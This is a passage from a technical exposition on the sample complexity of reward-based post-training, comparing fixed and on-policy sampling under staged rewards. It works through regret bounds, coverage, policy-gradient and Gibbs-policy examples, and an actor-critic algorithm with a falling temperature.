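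We choose k to grow like the logarithm of n/M. The probability of missing the cell then stays above one half, and the remaining weight shrinks like k^(−(γ−1)), which gives the logarithmic rate. The penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the best achievable value by at most a constant times ρ^(1−1/γ), so the conclusion still holds when ρ is small.

Suppose there is one prompt, one dimension and no regularization, with γ = 2, c_min = 0.5 and α = 1. The peaks in the proof are then steep enough that A3 requires a zoom depth of 12, which makes each cell 1/4096 as wide as the one before it. Under the formula, regret for the least favourable reward is at least 0.020 after a million observations and still at least 0.014 after a trillion.

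For the second part, the proof adds many small bumps with random signs to the stages around depth ρ^(−1/γ). A good policy has to get most of the signs right, but only responses that land in one very small cell carry any information about them.

### Where the bound is tight

Nishikawa and Suzuki also check whether fixed sampling can achieve the lower bound. In their Proposition 39, the learner divides the space into equal blocks, averages the observed rewards in each one and outputs the uniform distribution on the block with the highest average. With a million observations of one prompt in one dimension, it would use 512 blocks with nearly 2,000 observations each. Its regret is at most a constant times (log(e + n/M))^(−(γ−1)) + ρ · log(e + n/M). When regularization is weak enough, the second term is no larger than the first, so the method matches the lower bound up to a constant, and no other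 estimator can improve on its rate without changing the sampling policy.

Proposition 40 concerns the opposite case, where ρ stays fixed while n grows. The regret under fixed sampling then falls as (n/M)^(−2α/(2α+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, and adaptive sampling has the same exponent. The exponents match because the reward lies between −1 and 1, so a Gibbs policy at temperature ρ can make a response at most e^(2/ρ) times as likely as the uniform policy does. A critic that is accurate enough on uniform samples is therefore accurate enough on the responses the Gibbs policy samples.

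The constant in this guarantee is proportional to e^(2/ρ)/ρ, which is about 7 for ρ = 1 and about 5 billion for ρ = 0.1. The exact disadvantage of fixed sampling is still unknown, because the lower bound has ρ^(−1/γ) in the exponent and this upper bound has 1/ρ, which is larger for small ρ. But the disadvantage is much smaller when the penalty keeps the final policy close to the reference.

### When the reference policy already favours good responses

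The main objection to applying Theorem 5 to language models is that nobody trains them by sampling random bits. A pretrained model already assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences, valid algebra and familiar proof strategies, so it may reach deep cells far more often than a uniform policy.

Other fixed policies have a similar worst case to the uniform policy. In the two-choice rewards, any policy gives at least one of the two candidates for the next cell at most half of its probability within the current cell. Choosing the less likely candidate every time produces a nested reward whose k-th cell has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ under that policy. The rest of the proof is the same except for the constants. A pretrained model can do better only to the extent that it gives higher probability to outputs with higher reward, which it often will because people wrote its training data.

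Coverage measures how well the reference policy π₀ agrees with π\*, the best policy for the regularized objective. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines the coverage coefficient as the largest value of π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y. A small coefficient means good coverage. If π\* always produces one particular response, the coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of that response under π₀, which is also the average number of samples from π₀ needed to see it once.

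If the best policy in the bit ladder always outputs the target, a reference policy that flips fair coins has a coefficient of 1,024 for ten bits, while one that gets each bit right with probability 0.9 has a coefficient of about 3. For a hundred bits, the coefficients are about 10³⁰ and 38,000. Pretraining helps greatly here, but the coefficient still grows exponentially with length unless the error rate per step falls as tasks get longer.

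### What coverage does and does not limit

Foster and colleagues count generated responses separately from observed rewards, whereas Theorem 5 counts them together. They study policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference policy, depend linearly on d known features of each response. In this setting, an algorithm with an exploration bonus needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to reach regret ε, however poor the coverage is.

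Poor coverage means that generating a good response can take many samples or a lot of computation. In the hard case, a single hidden response earns a high reward and the reference policy rarely produces it. An algorithm must either search through the possible parameter settings, which takes time exponential in d, or sample until the response turns up, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient (at most exp(R/ρ), where R is the range of the reward). This limit applies even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, so on-policy sampling does not remove it.

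The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to both limits. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only when the features of a pair differ in a way earlier pairs do not cover. It then samples from a policy based on its current reward estimate, but does not use that estimate for responses whose features remain poorly covered. The number of rewards it needs does not depend on the coverage coefficient, but the number of responses it generates grows polynomially with it.

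The same idea would let a learner avoid the bound in Theorem 5 for a nested reward, because the theorem counts every random response as an observation. If only scored responses counted, the learner could discard every response outside the deepest cell it had found and score the rest. The responses it kept would be uniformly distributed within that cell, as if it had sampled there directly. But if each cell is a quarter as wide as the one before, the learner would have to generate about a million responses for each one it kept from the tenth cell.

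Generating from a chosen prefix avoids this waste, which makes a large difference for staged tasks. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient that compares the two policies one token at a time, given the tokens so far. For some tasks, such as the bit ladder with a coin-flipping reference policy, this coefficient is at most 2 while the coefficient for whole responses is at least 2ᴴ, where H is the number of tokens. They give an algorithm that explores from partial responses and needs only polynomially many samples in the token-level coefficient. The algorithm requires the best policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which a linear reward does not guarantee.

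*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports a similar split for a different class of algorithms. With a reward only for the complete answer, the number of reward queries needed depends on how likely the base model is to produce correct responses. If the base model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, improving on its error rate can take exponentially many queries. With rewards for intermediate steps, the number grows only linearly with the length of the response and with a token-level measure of the base model.

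Fitting a better reward model to the same responses also has a limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a reward model with mean squared error ε² on responses from the reference policy. They use an average version of coverage, C, the mean of π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over responses from the comparison policy π\*. Any algorithm that relies on such a reward model has regret of at least (1/4) · √(C · ε²) in some cases. In the earlier example of a critic that knew only the first five bits of the ladder, C is 1,024 and ε² is about 0.08, so the worst-case regret is at least about 2.3 points. The policy in that example lost about 4 points.

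### Does pretraining provide enough coverage?

The largest probability ratio is a strict measure, since a single rare but good response can make it enormous. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the fraction of a good policy's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model. The paper proves that this fraction determines, up to constants, how far the best of about N samples falls short of the good policy. It says that reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, but that this is less well understood.

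They also show that training a model to predict the next token can improve coverage without a penalty that grows with the length of the text. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the model grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage did not get worse. Coverage could also decline during training while the divergence kept falling, so the usual training loss is an unreliable guide to how easy later reward training will be.

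This helps with stages that the training data already resolve. But Chen and colleagues measure coverage relative to the data, and they consider a model unlikely to cover a task that the data do not. A model trained on thousands of proofs that use a certain theorem may easily find the first several steps of a new proof, then assign the correct next step no more probability than the alternatives. From that point on, the same rare-event calculation applies. Pretraining is therefore best understood as a head start of several stages, after which Theorem 5 describes what happens.

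### Collecting data in a few rounds

Updating the sampling policy after every batch can be inconvenient, especially when people supply the rewards. A compromise is to collect a large batch, train on it, collect another from the improved policy, and repeat this for a few rounds.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy learning can work very well when the learner compares pairs of responses and the policies are linear in known features. Learning from the reference policy alone takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons to estimate the policy's parameters with error ε, where C is again a measure of coverage. On-policy learning takes roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the parameters. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning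 from the reference policy takes 10 million comparisons and on-policy learning takes 250,000. The number of rounds grows only like log(R/ε), which is about 6 here. If half of each batch comes from a specially designed distribution over prompts and responses, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C.

With purely on-policy sampling, the first batch must be at least about as large as C, because a smaller one gives the learner too little information to improve its sampling. Later rounds are unusually productive in the linear model because every comparison provides information about the same d parameters, so data from ordinary responses help predict the reward of rare ones. In a nested reward, however, data from outside a cell do not help predict the stage inside it.

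In Lipschitz bandits, the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and regret adds up over all T attempts. Feng, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback*, prove that about log log T batches are necessary and sufficient for the best possible regret rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For a trillion attempts, log log T is only about 3.3. Lyu and Huang (2026), in *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits*, find that a learner with little memory needs more batches. Neither result applies to a nested reward, because its stages become steeper without limit as the cells shrink.

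A rough calculation shows how a few rounds of sampling can help with a nested reward. Suppose there are a million observations for one prompt, γ = 2, and each cell is a quarter as wide as the one before. Resolving stage k takes k⁴ observations from the cell where it is visible, because later stages are weaker and harder to distinguish from noise. In each round, the learner samples uniformly from the deepest cell found so far.

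| Rounds | Observations per round | Stages resolved | Share of total weight still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 9 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 250,000 | 13 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 17 | 3.5% |
| One per stage | As many as the stage needs | 21 | 2.8% |

Two rounds achieve more than half of the possible reduction in unresolved weight, and four achieve about four fifths. This depends heavily on cell width. If each cell is 1/4096 as wide as the last, one round resolves only 2 stages and four rounds resolve 5, because almost every new stage needs its own round. A few rounds therefore give most of the benefit when one batch can get through several stages, either because the cells are wide or because the reference policy already favours the right continuations.

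## Why a learning policy concentrates on the rewarded region

The estimate for collecting data in a few rounds assumed that the learner could move its sampling into the deepest cell it had found. On-policy training does this automatically. When responses in some region earn more reward than others, training makes them more likely, so more of the next batch comes from that region. Under a staged reward, the next stage is visible there, so the new batch contains information that the old one lacked. Learning that stage then raises the probability of a smaller region, and the process repeats.

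The strength of this feedback loop depends on how the policy turns reward into probability. The calculation is short for policy gradients on the bit ladder and for Gibbs policies.

### Policy gradients on the bit ladder

A policy gradient method changes a policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Suppose each bit j of the ladder has its own parameter θⱼ, and the policy sets that bit correctly with probability pⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−θⱼ)), independently of the other bits. This probability is 1/2 at θⱼ = 0 and higher when θⱼ is positive, although the learner does not know in advance which bit value is correct.

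The expected staged reward is

J = p₁ + p₁p₂ + … + p₁p₂⋯pₖ

Bit j affects only the terms from the j-th onwards, and the derivative of pⱼ with respect to θⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The gradient on bit j is therefore

∂J/∂θⱼ = (1 − pⱼ) · (p₁⋯pⱼ + p₁⋯pⱼ₊₁ + … + p₁⋯pₖ)

When every probability is 1/2, this equals 2⁻ʲ − 2^(−(k+1)). With the outcome-only reward, J has only its last term, and the gradient on every bit is 2^(−(k+1)). For ten bits, the numbers are as follows:

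| Payoff and progress | Gradient on bit 1 | Gradient on bit 6 | Gradient on bit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, nothing learned | 0.4995 | 0.0151 | 0.0005 |
| Staged, first five bits certain | 0 | 0.484 | 0.0156 |
| Staged, first nine bits certain | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outcome-only, nothing learned | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The last bit starts with the same gradient under both payoffs, so the staged reward does not make it easier to learn at first. But the staged reward gives the early bits a strong gradient, and each early bit that becomes certain doubles the gradient on every later bit. The last bit's gradient grows from 0.0005 to 0.25 by the time the other nine are certain. If the first m bits are certain, the gradient on a later bit j is 2^(−(j−m)) − 2^(−(k−m+1)), the same as if the ladder began at bit m + 1.

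This makes a large difference to training time. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, every bit of the ten-bit staged ladder reaches a probability of at least 0.9 in fewer than 2,300 steps, compared with about 5,700 for the outcome-only ladder. With twenty bits, the staged ladder takes fewer than 9,000 steps and the outcome-only ladder about 2.4 million.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the gradient from attempts. A standard estimate for bit j is (R − R̄)(bⱼ − pⱼ), where R is the reward of the attempt, R̄ is the policy's average reward, and bⱼ is 1 if the bit was correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt with above-average reward makes all of its bits more likely, including the bits after the first mistake, even though they had no effect on the reward. The changes to these later bits cancel on average, but they add noise.

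With a random policy on the ten-bit staged ladder, a batch needs about 2 million attempts for the expected change to the tenth bit to be as large as its standard error. Once the policy always gets the first nine bits right and the tenth is still random, one attempt is enough. The average reward is then 9.5, so a correct tenth bit gives (10 − 9.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and a wrong one gives (9 − 9.5)(0 − 0.5) = 0.25. Every attempt therefore produces exactly the expected update.

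The policy therefore learns the bits roughly in order, without explicit instruction to start with the first one. An easy-to-hard order that arises this way is called an implicit curriculum.

### Concentration in a Gibbs policy

A Gibbs policy weights each response by an exponential of its reward, so it can concentrate in a single update. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, the temperature is 0.25, and responses in one quarter of the space earn a reward of 1. Responses in a smaller region inside that quarter, covering a sixteenth of the whole space, earn a further 1/4. Responses outside the quarter earn nothing.

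Suppose the first batch reveals only the reward of 1. The Gibbs policy multiplies the relative probability of the quarter by e⁴, about 54.6. Once a later batch reveals the extra 1/4, the inner region's factor becomes e⁵, about 148.4. Dividing by the total gives these probabilities:

| Region | Reference policy | First reward known | Both rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the quarter | 0.750 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
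| Rest of the quarter | 0.1875 | 0.711 | 0.505 |
| Inner region | 0.0625 | 0.237 | 0.458 |

The middle column shows the feedback loop. The inner region becomes almost four times as likely before there is any evidence that it is special, only because it lies inside the quarter. The expected number of responses that land there in a batch of 1,000 rises from about 63 to 237. Those responses reveal the second reward, which raises the probability again, to about 0.46.

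Even then, the rest of the quarter remains more likely than the inner region, because it is three times as large and the extra reward multiplies the inner region's relative probability by only e, about 2.7. The two become equally likely at a temperature of 0.25/log 3, or about 0.23. At a temperature of 0.1, the inner region has a probability of 0.80.

A policy that has to follow many stages therefore needs a falling temperature, because later stages have less weight. If the weights fall as 1/k² and each cell is a quarter of the one before, the tenth stage needs a temperature of about 0.009 to make its best quarter as likely as the rest of its cell. An error of 0.05 in an estimated reward changes a response's relative probability by about 25 percent at a temperature of 0.23, but by a factor of more than 200 at 0.009. Starting at the lower temperature would therefore be risky, and the temperature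 should fall only as fast as the estimates improve.

### The actor-critic algorithm

Nishikawa and Suzuki build their algorithm around this balance. Reinforcement learning researchers call it an actor-critic algorithm, where the actor is the policy that generates responses. The learner keeps a score W(m, y), its running estimate of the reward of response y to prompt m. The score is constant within blocks made by repeated halving, and the blocks become smaller where the learner has explored further. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

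1. The score starts at zero everywhere, so the first policy is the reference policy.
2. At iteration h, the actor is the Gibbs policy for the current score. It generates each response with probability proportional to exp(W/ϑₕ), where ϑₕ is the temperature for that iteration.
3. Prompts arrive at random, and the actor generates a response to each, bit by bit. A stopping rule chooses a prefix of the response, and the learner observes that prefix's average reward plus noise.
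4. The learner fits a new critic to the whole batch by least squares, including the responses that stopped early.
5. The critic's predictions replace the score in the blocks that the actor considers likely enough. The other blocks keep their old score.
6. The next iteration works one halving deeper. After the last iteration, the learner outputs the Gibbs policy for the final score.

The stopping rule uses a fixed threshold, κ₀. At iteration h, it checks the actor's probability for each prefix of the response from depth 1 to depth h. Generation stops at the first prefix with a probability below κ₀, and the learner queries that prefix. If no prefix falls below κ₀, the actor continues a little further, by a depth called the look-ahead, and the learner queries the longer prefix. The look-ahead is one halving when regularization is weak, and grows very slowly with the number of observations in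 the version for large budgets. A language model already computes these probabilities while it generates, so the rule needs no additional model.

In the earlier example with a line from 0 to 64, the average rewards of the four quarters are 0.200, 0.600, 0.867 and 0.333. If the learner has these averages, the Gibbs policy at a temperature of 0.2 gives the quarters probabilities of 0.03, 0.19, 0.73 and 0.05. For this example, the threshold is 0.1 and the look-ahead is one halving.

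- A response that begins with 00 lies in the first quarter. Its first bit passes, since the left half has a probability of 0.22, but the two-bit prefix does not. Generation stops, and the learner queries the quarter's average again.
- A response that begins with 10 lies in the third quarter and passes both checks. The actor adds a third bit, and the learner queries half of the quarter. The two halves have average rewards of 0.963 and 0.771. Without the second stage, they would be 0.900 and 0.833, so this is the first query that contains any information about that stage.

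Continuing the first response would not have helped, because that quarter has no second stage. Stopping early still uses one observation, but it gives the critic a record of how poor the region is.

The update uses the same threshold. In the example, the second and third quarters pass, so the critic's predictions for their halves replace the old scores. The first and fourth quarters keep their old scores. The threshold excludes unlikely regions because the critic has little recent data on them and could be badly wrong there. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most 1/κ₀ blocks can pass for each prompt, which is ten when the threshold is 0.1. Nishikawa and Suzuki compare this mask to trust-region methods, which limit how far a single update can move a policy.

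### Lowering the temperature

The temperature is proportional to the weight of the stage that the current depth has reached:

ϑₕ = t₀ · cᵢ, where i = 1 + h/ℓ, rounded down

Here ℓ is the smallest zoom depth, cᵢ is the weight of stage i, and t₀ is a small constant. The learner can calculate the whole schedule in advance from the rate at which the weights shrink.

For the line example, the table compares a fixed temperature of 0.2 with one that is 0.2 times the weight of the latest stage and so falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then 0.022. The comparison assumes that the learner has measured all the relevant averages exactly.

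| Cell | Probability under a random policy | Temperature fixed at 0.2 | Falling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.250 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.063 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Third | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

With the fixed temperature, the policy still does much better than random sampling, but it reaches each new cell less often than the last. With the falling temperature, most responses continue to reach the deepest known cell, so a batch of a given size provides about as many observations of the tenth stage as of the second. The learner still needs larger batches for the later, weaker stages.

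When regularization is weak, the algorithm continues until it runs out of observations and outputs its last policy. The regularization strength ρ does not affect how it explores. When the budget is large, it stops exploring once it has resolved the stages that matter at temperature ρ, then uses at least half of its observations on a final batch of responses sampled at that temperature. It queries these responses at a finer depth and updates the score everywhere.

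The final update also limits how far the score can move from its previous value. Nishikawa and Suzuki show why this matters with an example in which the reward is zero everywhere, but the critic wrongly predicts 1 in a tiny region. The region has probability e^(−1/(2ρ)) under the reference policy, or 0.0045 percent for ρ = 0.05, so the error barely affects the critic's average accuracy. The Gibbs policy would nevertheless put more than 99.99 percent of its probability there, gain no reward, and incur a penalty of about 0.5. Limiting the change prevents a new error of this size from concentrating the policy on the wrong region.

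### Why the correct path stays likely

The algorithm could still fail if it lost the correct path at some depth, because the blocks it refined afterwards would contain no later stages. Nishikawa and Suzuki rule this out by induction. They show that if the scores are accurate enough at one depth, the policy keeps sampling the correct block, which makes the scores accurate enough at the next depth.

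Each block's score only needs to be accurate to within a small fraction of the weight of the stage that was relevant when the learner created the block. With γ = 2, the allowed error is about 100 times larger for a block that left the path at the first stage than for a new block at the tenth. The learner therefore does not have to keep returning to old mistakes to measure them more precisely.

The proof begins with the whole space, which always has probability 1. It then repeats four steps:

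1. Suppose the current depth has reached stage k. A block that left the path at an earlier stage a has missed the rewards of stages a + 1 to k. Its average reward is lower than the correct block's by at least (c_min/2) · (cₐ₊₁ + … + cₖ) − 3cₖ. The permitted errors in the scores can hide at most half of the first term, apart from a constant times cₖ.
2. The wrong regions are much larger than the correct block, and the region that left one stage earlier can be larger again by a factor of B, the largest number of blocks in one zoom. But its responses have also missed another stage. The constant t₀ is small enough for this loss to divide their relative probability by at least 2B. The total probability of each earlier region is therefore at most half that of the next, and the sum stays bounded however many stages there are.
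3. The correct block therefore has a probability of at least some positive constant p\*, which does not depend on the depth. The threshold κ₀ is p\*/2, so the block passes and the learner queries the smaller blocks inside it. With a look-ahead of one, each of these has a probability of at least κ₀ · 2⁻ᵈ in d dimensions.
4. A new critic with a small average error on the batch cannot have a large error on any of these blocks, since each accounts for a fixed share of the data. The new scores are accurate enough for the next depth, and the argument starts again.

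Each batch has a small chance of producing an inaccurate critic, but the batches are large enough that these chances add up to a small total. The proof also shows that the probability of having left the path j halvings earlier falls exponentially with j, so most observations come from near the current end of the path.

The constant p\* can be extremely small. In the earlier example, with one dimension, γ = 2, c_min = 0.5 and a zoom depth of 12, the proof requires t₀ to be at most about 0.0035, so the temperature starts at about 0.002 and is 100 times lower by the tenth stage. Even with the largest permitted t₀, the guaranteed probability of the correct block is below 10^(−13,000). The induction establishes that the probability does not shrink towards zero with depth, but it does not give a practical estimate of its value. In the line example the probability stayed above 0.7, which suggests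 that it can be far larger than the guaranteed minimum.

The guarantee is weak partly because choosing the right half of a cell can be difficult in the middle of a stage. The cell's highest peak can be narrow and surrounded by low rewards, so the half that contains it may have the lower average. At a very low temperature, the policy puts almost all of its probability on the wrong half. The proof covers this case because the difference between the halves is at most a constant times the stage's weight, but the exponential of that constant divided by t₀ is enormous. A practical version would probably need a higher temperature or a longer look-ahead in such cases. Nishikawa and Suzuki leave experiments to future work.

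### When greedy sampling explores enough

The algorithm samples from the Gibbs policy of its current reward estimate, with no bonus for unfamiliar responses. This is called greedy sampling, but it still has some randomness, unlike the greedy learner that always chooses the option with the highest average. Whether that randomness is enough depends on the temperature and on how often the reference policy tries good responses.

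Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that does use a bonus. It knows a list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In each round, it fits the past rewards by least squares and adds a bonus to every action on which the plausible candidates still disagree. It then samples from the Gibbs policy of the total. Over T rounds, the sum of its regularised regret is at most a constant times

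(1/ρ) · D · log(NT)

for a fixed probability of failure. D is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often a new action can surprise a learner that has already fitted all its earlier data.

The total regularised regret grows only logarithmically with T because the regret in each round depends on the square of the error in the estimated reward. Halving the error reduces that round's regret by about three quarters. Earlier bounds did not account for this and grew like √T.

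*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the bonus is not always necessary. It proves logarithmic regret for greedy sampling when the learner compares pairs of responses, and in its experiments greedy sampling performed about as well as more complicated methods. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, then remove the eluder dimension from the guarantee. When the learner observes rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is a constant times

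(1/ρ) · e^(2/ρ) · log T · log(NT)

The proof relies on Gibbs policies staying close to the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, any two Gibbs policies at the same temperature assign each action probabilities within a factor of e^(2/ρ) of each other. So actions that are likely under the current policy also had some probability under every earlier one. If the reward estimate fits the earlier data well, its squared error under the current policy after t rounds is therefore at most about e^(2/ρ)/t, up to logarithmic factors. Summing 1/t over all T rounds gives the factor log T.

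This argument does not rely on the policy improving, because data from the reference policy alone would support the same kind of estimate, as with fixed sampling at a constant ρ. Greedy sampling explores enough in this theorem because the reference policy already does. The theorem explains why a bonus can be unnecessary, but not why on-policy sampling finds deep stages so much faster than fixed sampling.

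The factor e^(2/ρ) grows quickly as ρ falls. Ignoring constants, with a million rounds and an eluder dimension of 1,000, the greedy guarantee is better than the guarantee with a bonus only when ρ is above about 0.47.

### Why weak regularization changes the answer

Suppose there are two responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of one in a million. The learner initially estimates that both earn 0, so it samples from the reference policy until it draws the better response.

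If ρ = 1, missing the better response hardly matters. The best regularised policy chooses it only about 2.7 times in a million, and never finding it lowers the regularised objective by about 0.000002. If ρ = 0.02, the best policy chooses it almost always, and never finding it lowers the objective by about 0.72, which is the reward of 1 minus the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy. Lowering ρ therefore makes finding the better response matter much more, but the learner still has to wait for an event with a probability of one in a million.

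*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for Online DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons between its own responses. With only two possible responses and ρ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with a probability that does not shrink as ρ falls, every policy in the first (1/2) · e^(1/(8ρ)) rounds has a regret of at least 1/8. For ρ = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Online DPO always samples from the current policy, but this does not solve the problem when that policy almost never tries the response that would change it.

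Xie and colleagues add a bonus to the training objective that favours responses outside the range of the existing data. They prove that the resulting algorithm can learn efficiently even when the reference policy has poor coverage. In a small test, it matched versions of DPO without this bonus while using much less preference data.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies preferences that a single reward function may not be able to describe. Here too, if exploration comes only from the policy's own updates, the regret bound can be exponential in the inverse of the regularization strength. The paper's algorithm removes this exponential factor by searching for opposing policies whose responses expose poorly explored parts of the problem. With the same amount of computation, a practical approximation of the algorithm performed better than the standard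 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model.

However, a bonus does not preserve logarithmic regret at every temperature. For K unrelated actions, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves an upper bound of about (K/ρ) · log² T and a lower bound smaller by only one factor of log T. When ρ is small enough, the problem is almost the same as ordinary reward maximisation, and the rate becomes √(KT), which does not depend on ρ.

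Wang and colleagues also tested the change from strong to weak regularization. They used three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, and ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds at temperatures from 2 down to 0.0005. At high and moderate temperatures, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the algorithm with the bonus, which wasted attempts on actions that the reference policy would have tried anyway. At low temperatures, greedy sampling could stay on a poor action, and the algorithm with the bonus eventually did better. The experiment is far smaller than any language-model task, but the change was in the direction the theory predicts.

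The nested reward avoids this problem even without regularization. The reference policy is uniform, so the next cell always occupies a fixed share of the current one, and the average rewards guide the policy towards it at every step. In the example with two responses, nothing guides the policy from the bad response to the good one. The same is true for a pretrained model that almost never produces the correct next step.

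## How many reward observations a staged reward requires

If a learning policy keeps reaching the newest cell, that cell's small size adds little to the number of reward observations the next stage requires. That number then depends mainly on how small the stage's rewards are compared with the noise in each observation.

The average of m noisy observations has a typical error proportional to 1/√m, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² observations. Stage i has a weight proportional to i^(−γ), and the learner has to estimate average rewards about that precisely to tell which block contains the next cell. Leaving out constants, the cost follows in three steps:

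1. Stage i takes about i^(2γ) observations.
2. The first H stages together take about H^(2γ+1), so n observations reach a depth of about n^(1/(2γ+1)).
3. The stages after H have a total weight of about H^(−(γ−1)), which is roughly what a policy loses by stopping there.

Substituting the depth from step 2 into step 3 gives a regret of about n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)). With γ = 2, stage i takes i⁴ observations and the regret falls as n^(−1/5).

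The table compares this with fixed uniform sampling for γ = 2, where each cell is a quarter as wide as the one before. The last column is the k⁴ observations that stage k needs times the 4^(k−1) draws it takes to land where that stage is visible.

| Stage k | Learning policy: resolve stages 1 to k | Fixed sampling: visit the k-th cell once | Fixed sampling: resolve stage k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 979 | 1,024 | 160,000 |
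| 10 | 25,333 | 1.05 million | 2.6 billion |
| 20 | 722,666 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The difference is larger when the cells are narrower. With γ = 2, A3 requires a zoom depth of at least 8, and the learner needs a batch for each of the eight halvings in a stage. Ten stages then require about 203,000 observations, while fixed sampling needs about 10²⁴ draws to reach the tenth cell once.

These figures show how the required number of reward observations grows, but they do not predict how many a real training run would need. Nishikawa and Suzuki's proof guarantees only an extremely small probability of the correct block, and its batch sizes increase with the inverse of that probability.

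### The price of halving the regret

With γ = 2, halving the regret takes 32 times as many observations. Counted as in the table, a million observations resolve 21 stages and leave 2.8 percent of the total weight unresolved, while 32 million resolve 43 stages and leave 1.4 percent. Under the logarithmic bound for fixed sampling, halving the regret requires roughly squaring the number of observations, for example from a million to a trillion.

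Both prices depend heavily on how quickly the weights shrink:

| γ | Learning policy: multiply n by | Fixed sampling: replace n by about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.3 billion | n¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1.5 | 256 | n⁴ |
| 2 | 32 | n² |
| 3 | 11.3 | n^1.41 |

When γ is close to 1, the late stages hold so much of the reward that a policy's reward barely rises even as it learns. With on-policy sampling, the learner doesn't have to search for a small cell, but it still has to measure many stages with faint reward signals.

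### Upper and lower bounds

Nishikawa and Suzuki prove these rates for M prompts with unrelated rewards, where each stage has smoothness α in d dimensions. Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on the regret of the actor-critic algorithm, and Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on the regret of even the best learner on the least favourable reward. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and ζ = 2 + d/(2α).

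| Situation | Upper bound for the algorithm | Lower bound for every learner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak regularization | (n/M^ζ)^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)) | (n/M)^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)) |
| Large budget | ρ · (nρ^(2+1/γ)/M)^(−2α/(2α+d)) | The same |

The weak-regularization row applies when ρ is at most a constant times (n/M)^(−γ/(2γ+1)). The upper bound for large budgets requires ρ to be at least about (n/M^ζ)^(−γ/(2γ+1)) times a logarithmic factor. Theorem 3 also requires n to be at least M^ζ.

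For a fixed number of prompts, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. The lower bounds hold even with unlimited computation and memory and any adaptive choice of queries, so a better search method could not improve these rates.

### When the budget limits the depth

When regularization is weak, the learner runs out of observations before it has resolved every stage that the best policy would use. Most of its regret comes from the stages it never reached.

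The condition on ρ keeps the penalty smaller than this loss. A policy that has narrowed its responses to one block after H halvings has a KL divergence of at most d · H · log 2, so its penalty grows like ρH. The penalty stays below the unresolved weight, H^(−(γ−1)), if ρ is below about H^(−γ). With one prompt, γ = 2 and a million observations, this threshold is about 0.004.

Smoothness and dimension do not appear in this rate because the learner only has to choose the right one of 2ᵈ blocks at each halving, and that number does not grow with depth. The learner does not need the exact shape of the reward inside the last block, since every response there loses at most about the remaining weight. Smoothness and dimension still affect the constants, which can be very large when d is large.

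The proof of the lower bound shows that no learner can avoid making the reward observations needed to measure the faint stages. It reuses the rewards in which each stage peaks in one of two places. The first s − 1 stages are fixed, and a coin flip decides where each of the next s stages peaks.

The reward of a response depends on where it first leaves the correct path, so one query cannot give much information about many coin flips at once. The proof adds up the overlap between the records that competing rewards produce. This total starts at s, and each query reduces it by at most a constant times s^(−2γ), the squared weight of stage s. Separating the rewards therefore takes about s^(2γ+1) queries, and a learner that makes fewer has a fixed chance of missing the last cell.

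Unlike the logarithmic bound for fixed sampling, this argument needs noisy observations.

### When regularization limits the depth

With a larger budget, the penalty determines the useful depth, because only about ρ^(−1/γ) stages matter at temperature ρ. By the earlier count, reaching that depth takes about ρ^(−(2+1/γ)) observations per prompt. For γ = 2 and ρ = 0.01, that is ten stages and about 100,000 observations. This estimate rounds the sum up to H⁵; the first table gives the unrounded sum, 25,333.

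The learner uses its remaining reward observations to learn the shape of the reward around the correct path. It needs to know this shape as well as the right block because the best policy is now a Gibbs policy that spreads its probability over many good responses.

Smoothness and dimension matter here for the same reason as in ordinary curve fitting. Suppose a learner divides a d-dimensional region into N pieces and estimates the reward in each:

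- The error from treating each piece as simple is about N^(−α/d), or N^(−2α/d) when squared. Smoother functions and fewer dimensions make it smaller.
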